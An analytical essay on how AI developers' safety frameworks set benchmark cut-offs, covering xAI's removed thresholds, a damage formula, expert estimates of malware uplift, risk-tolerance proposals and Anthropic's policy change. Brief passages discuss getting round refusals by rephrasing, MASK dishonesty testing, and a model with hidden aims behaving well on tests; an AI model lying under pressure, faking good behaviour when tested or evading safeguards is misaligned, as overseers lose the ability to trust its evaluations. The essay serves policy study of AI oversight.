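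A model at 15% on VCT does about two thirds as well as specialists answering questions in their own field. A model at 65% on WMDP-Bio scores lower than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Crossing the VCT cut-off therefore looks more serious, even though that cut-off is much lower. We can't tell from the scores how much more serious it is. xAI lists no scores for untrained people, and if they could already reach 12% on VCT with a search engine, a model at 15% would add little.

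### How the numbers disappeared

That August, xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a finished framework. It kept VCT, WMDP, BioLP-Bench and Cybench as tests but set no cut-off on any of them. The only remaining numerical limits were on the model's behaviour. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

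| Version | Cut-offs on capability | Limits on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | six examples | examples for lying on MASK and for the model's values |
| August 2025 | none | answer rate below 1 in 20, dishonesty below 1 in 2 |
| December 2025 | none | the same two |
| June 2026 | none | none with a number |

A capability cut-off concerns what a model can do, while an answer rate measures how often the safeguards fail to stop it, and a dishonesty rate measures what the model tends to do. A developer that tracked only the answer rate would not notice if a model became far better at virology while that rate stayed at 1 in 50.

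A developer can defensibly ignore capability if it assumes the worst about it and relies on safeguards. xAI tended towards this approach for biology and chemistry, where filters block help with critical steps such as acquiring pathogens. The safeguards then have to be strong, and an answer rate just under 1 in 20 is weak evidence that they are. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted questions. If its refusals were random, someone who asked for the same information in 50 different ways would have an 87% chance of at least one answer. If it always refused the same 96% of questions, asking again would not help, but a trick for getting round refusals might make it answer nearly all of them. xAI did not state whether its test questions include such tricks.

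xAI set no numerical limit for hacking. It relied on the model's ordinary refusals, on the grounds that outside testers had found its models less skilled than a human professional.

In December, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with a new California law. It adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The August version had started at more than 100 deaths. xAI lowered the amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe but kept both test limits, which suggests that it had never calculated the limits from the amount of harm.

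The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer contains any numerical limits, and it names no benchmark. It mentions risk tiers, thresholds and safety margins without giving their values, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In the same document, xAI treats hacking as a more serious danger than it did in 2025, writing that frontier models with suitable software can already give attackers meaningful help.

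### From a score to damage

A high score leads to harm only through several further steps. The model has to do as well on the real task as on the test. Its help has to give someone a better chance of success than they would have had without it, which is the uplift. People have to attempt the attack and get past the model's safeguards, and a successful attack has to cause damage. In a simple form,

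extra damage per year = actors × attempts per actor × share of attempts where safeguards fail × rise in success rate × damage per success

Suppose a model scores 60% on each of two tests, one on facts about computer security and one on writing working attacks. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Security facts | Writing attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 60% | 60% |
| Actors | 100 | 25 |
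| Attempts per actor each year | 2 | 2 |
| Share of attempts where safeguards fail | 50% | 10% |
| Success rate without the model | 10% | 10% |
| Success rate with the model | 11% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $20 million |
| Extra expected damage per year | $1 million | $10 million |

At the same score, the skill of writing attacks adds ten times as much expected damage as the other skill, even though fewer people use it and the safeguards against it work better. Setting a 60% cut-off on both tests would treat the two skills alike.

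The score affects this calculation only through the rise in attackers' success rate, which may not rise in proportion to the score. If attackers fail mainly because they can't get into a network, a model's score at writing malicious code could go from 30% to 60% without helping them. Once the model can also get them into the network, a few more points might raise their success rate a great deal.

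The formula also assumes a fixed number of actors. A model that makes an attack easier may lead more people to try it. For those people, the added risk is their whole success rate, not just the increase due to the model.

### Asking experts for one of the links

Most of these quantities are unknown. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to estimate one of them in a pilot study. Their scenario is an attack by criminals on a large company, and it has six parts:

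- the number of criminal groups
- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the chance of getting in through a deceptive email
- the chance of creating and installing malware
- the chance of then achieving the aim, such as a ransom payment
- the damage from each successful attack

The study covers only the malware step. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that a group without a language model would have a 25% chance of succeeding at that step.

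Murray and colleagues selected five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench. The benchmark records the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, which is a good guide to how hard models find it. The experts estimated the criminals' chance of creating malware if a given puzzle was the hardest their model could solve. They worked alone for seven and a half minutes, discussed their estimates in one of two groups for five minutes, and then had two and a half minutes to revise them.

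The researchers invited twenty experts, and seven stayed to the end. Two people had misunderstood the question, so the researchers excluded their answers. The table averages the final estimates of the five experts whose figures the paper prints for every puzzle, three in group A and two in group B.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
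| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30% to 35% chance with models of the time, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a 40% to 65% chance with a model that has mastered Cybench. On the hardest puzzle, individual estimates were 70% to 75% in group A, while both members of group B estimated 38%.

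The groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many interconnected problems, which isolated puzzles leave out, and that few people know how to use a model well for such work. Because the estimates for each step of the scenario are multiplied together, this disagreement also affects the expected damage. If nothing else changed, a model that could solve the hardest puzzle would multiply that damage by 2.9 according to group A and by 1.5 according to group B.

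The close agreement within each group is weak evidence that either group is right. The experts had seen each other's estimates, so the five sets of estimates may amount to little more than two independent opinions. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had led them to think more about how realistic a puzzle was and less about how hard it was.

The time a puzzle takes is also an imperfect measure of danger. Group A's average estimate was lower for the two-hour puzzle than for the 42-minute one, and one member explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious but required less creativity. Some participants felt pulled to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others were unsure how well the company defended itself, or whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or just once. The question also assumed that the criminals could already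 use the model's full abilities, so the estimates don't account for safeguards.

Even so, they give a rough idea of what xAI's example cut-off of 30% on Cybench, or 12 of its 40 puzzles, would have meant. The fastest teams solved 14 puzzles in 32 minutes or less, so a model at the cut-off would probably have solved mostly those. Going by the 7-minute and 42-minute puzzles, the criminals' chance of creating malware would then be between 26% and 42%, compared with 25% without a model. At that score, group B would see almost no reason to act, while group A might see a good reason to.

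Murray and colleagues conclude that building more hacking puzzles would not settle the disagreement. They recommend tests closer to what attackers do, and trials that measure uplift directly.

### Pairing a danger limit with a safeguard limit

A cut-off would have a clearer meaning if its author first chose an acceptable level of harm and then derived the score from it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the Cybench pilot.

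The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, preferably as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a key risk indicator, such as a benchmark score, as a proxy for the danger. It also chooses a key control indicator, such as how often users get round the safeguards, as a proxy for their strength. Each indicator has a threshold. If a model reaches the risk threshold before its safeguards reach the control threshold, development stops until they do. Once the developer has fixed the tolerance and one of the thresholds, the other follows.

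The invented example above shows how. Suppose the developer accepts at most $5 million of extra expected damage a year from each skill. Rearranging the formula gives

highest allowed failure rate of safeguards = tolerance / (actors × attempts per actor × rise in success rate × damage per success)

For writing attacks, this is 5 / (25 × 2 × 0.10 × 20), or 5%. The safeguards fail 10% of the time, so the developer has to halve that rate. For security facts, the divisor is only $2 million, so the developer would stay within its tolerance with no safeguards. The 5% happens to equal xAI's limit of 1 in 20, but that limit isn't based on such a calculation. If each successful attack caused $200 million in damage, the limit would be ten times too high.

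Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of a complete rule. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They say such links between capability and risk are still difficult to establish. They also suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to master to raise criminals' chance of installing malware by ten percentage points, and building a benchmark from those tasks. A cut-off on that benchmark would have a real-world meaning from the start, but it would be only as reliable as the experts' estimates.

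In aviation, a regulator sets the risk tolerance. The US standard allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do the same for AI, and that developers should publish their own tolerances until regulators do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria based on the SaferAI proposal. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. On numerical thresholds for danger, eight companies scored 10% or less. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none showed in advance that its thresholds would keep the remaining risk within that tolerance. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which SaferAI itself wrote.

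Stelling and colleagues also report that no company specifies a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse. They seem to overlook xAI's answer rate, which anyone with access to the questions could measure.

### Evidence from people doing the work

Murray and colleagues had to ask experts about uplift because hardly anyone had measured it. Hardly anyone has measured it in biology either. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight developers in 2025 and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had come close to the maximum on most of the public sets, but not on VCT. The best model on VCT, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, which was still about twice the average of the expert virologists.

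Sceptics of the danger point to two obstacles that such tests hardly measure. Some laboratory skills come only from hands-on practice, and making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory that is hard to assemble without attracting attention. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but do not think they eliminate the risk, because virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as the main obstacle and quite a few people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out the danger.

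They were less satisfied with how Anthropic arrived at its uplift cut-offs. In the planning trial, the group without the model averaged 25%, so the upper cut-off, a five-fold uplift, would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic had not published the scoring range, so readers could not check whether scores above 100% were possible. The lower cut-off, a 2.8-fold uplift, would have required a reachable 70%, but Anthropic did not explain where the 2.8 came from either.

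Ho and Berg called for trials in which people do physical laboratory work. In 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this kind, with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. They found no significant benefit from access to a model on the primary outcome, but the interval around the estimated effect was wide.

A trial of this size could miss a large effect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half the participants had a model, and 10% of the others succeeded (an invented rate). The model would have to raise the success rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the model doubled the rate to 20%, the trial would probably miss it.

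The result is therefore evidence against a very large uplift from those models, and developers should hesitate to treat an expert-level VCT score as expert-level help. It cannot show that the uplift is small enough to ignore, or how much newer models would help.

Even a much larger trial would measure only part of the chain. Ho and Berg point out that laboratory trials can overstate uplift if the task is too simple, or if the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would have to find. The trials can also understate uplift, because real attackers may be more determined and have more time.

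### The case for and against fixed numbers

Scores are only weakly linked to harm, so a developer could reasonably decide to do without cut-offs. The main argument for keeping them is that outsiders can check them. A company that promises to act at a score of 50% commits itself before it knows how well its next model will do and how much a delay would cost, and everyone can see if it later changes the number.

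The history of xAI's limit on dishonesty partly supports this argument. About a week after publishing the limit of 1 in 2, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, according to its model card. xAI explained that the model was for programming rather than general use and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. The framework made no exception for either reason. Because the limit was a number, anyone could see that xAI had exceeded it, but xAI released the model anyway.

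Critics of the framework thought the limit was a poor one in any case. In one MASK question, a model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo and has to tell a tourist whether the zoo has living mammoths. The test counts the answer as a lie if it contradicts the one the model gives when asked neutrally. This shows whether a model puts its instructions ahead of the truth, which is only loosely related to whether it would pursue its own aims against its developer's wishes. A model with hidden aims would also have good reason to behave well on a test. Evasive answers do not count as dishonest, so a model could lie 45% of the time, evade the question another 45%, and still pass.

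A cut-off can also be relevant to the threat and still be useless because models already score above it. All of xAI's example numbers had this problem. A developer then has to raise the cut-off, which looks like weakening a promise, or keep it and explain away every crossing. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum has also argued that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Some companies therefore judge a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer, so if one of them lowers its standards, the baseline falls for all.

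Some thresholds avoid part of the problem because they are based on real-world effects instead of test scores. For example, OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model can't reach it by memorising answers, although measuring it requires judgement. Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of substantial acceleration, but its next framework referred only to substantial acceleration from historical rates.

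The law may give developers a reason to promise an overall judgement instead of a numerical limit. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that sets a dishonesty limit of 50% and then releases a model at 72% would be easier to accuse than one that promised only an overall judgement.

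### Anthropic's move to overall risk assessment

Anthropic had relied on rule-out cut-offs more openly than its competitors. At the time of Ho and Berg's review, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published clear cut-offs for individual biology tests. But a rule-out cut-off helps only while models score clearly below it, and by 2025 Anthropic's models no longer did so on every test.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, moved from rule-outs towards an assessment of overall risk. It is built around Risk Reports and plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change publicly and at length, and say that xAI and Google DeepMind had changed their frameworks without clear justification.

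A good argument for the new approach is that an overall assessment can cover every link in the chain, including the strength of the safeguards and the number of likely attackers, while a cut-off on a test covers only the first. In the invented example, an overall assessment would distinguish between the two 60% scores.

The objection is that it leaves more to the company's discretion. Anthropic chooses the evidence, weighs it and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has a commercial interest in that decision. Outside review may not make up for this. Under the earlier version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision, and the external reviewers checked only whether the company had followed its procedures.

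Anthropic had considerable discretion under the old system too. It was stricter with Claude Opus 4 than the uplift result required, and it relied on judgement to clear Opus 4.5 after the model scored just above a cut-off. Without the cut-offs, outsiders mainly lose a public signal that the company has something to explain.

A company could keep that signal within an overall assessment by announcing in advance which scores on which tests would trigger a new risk report, who would review the report, and how soon it would publish the reasons for its decision. Crossing a cut-off would only start an investigation, as in METR's template, so the cut-offs would not need an exact link to harm. The company would have to set them low enough to leave time for the investigation and replace each one before models made it obsolete.
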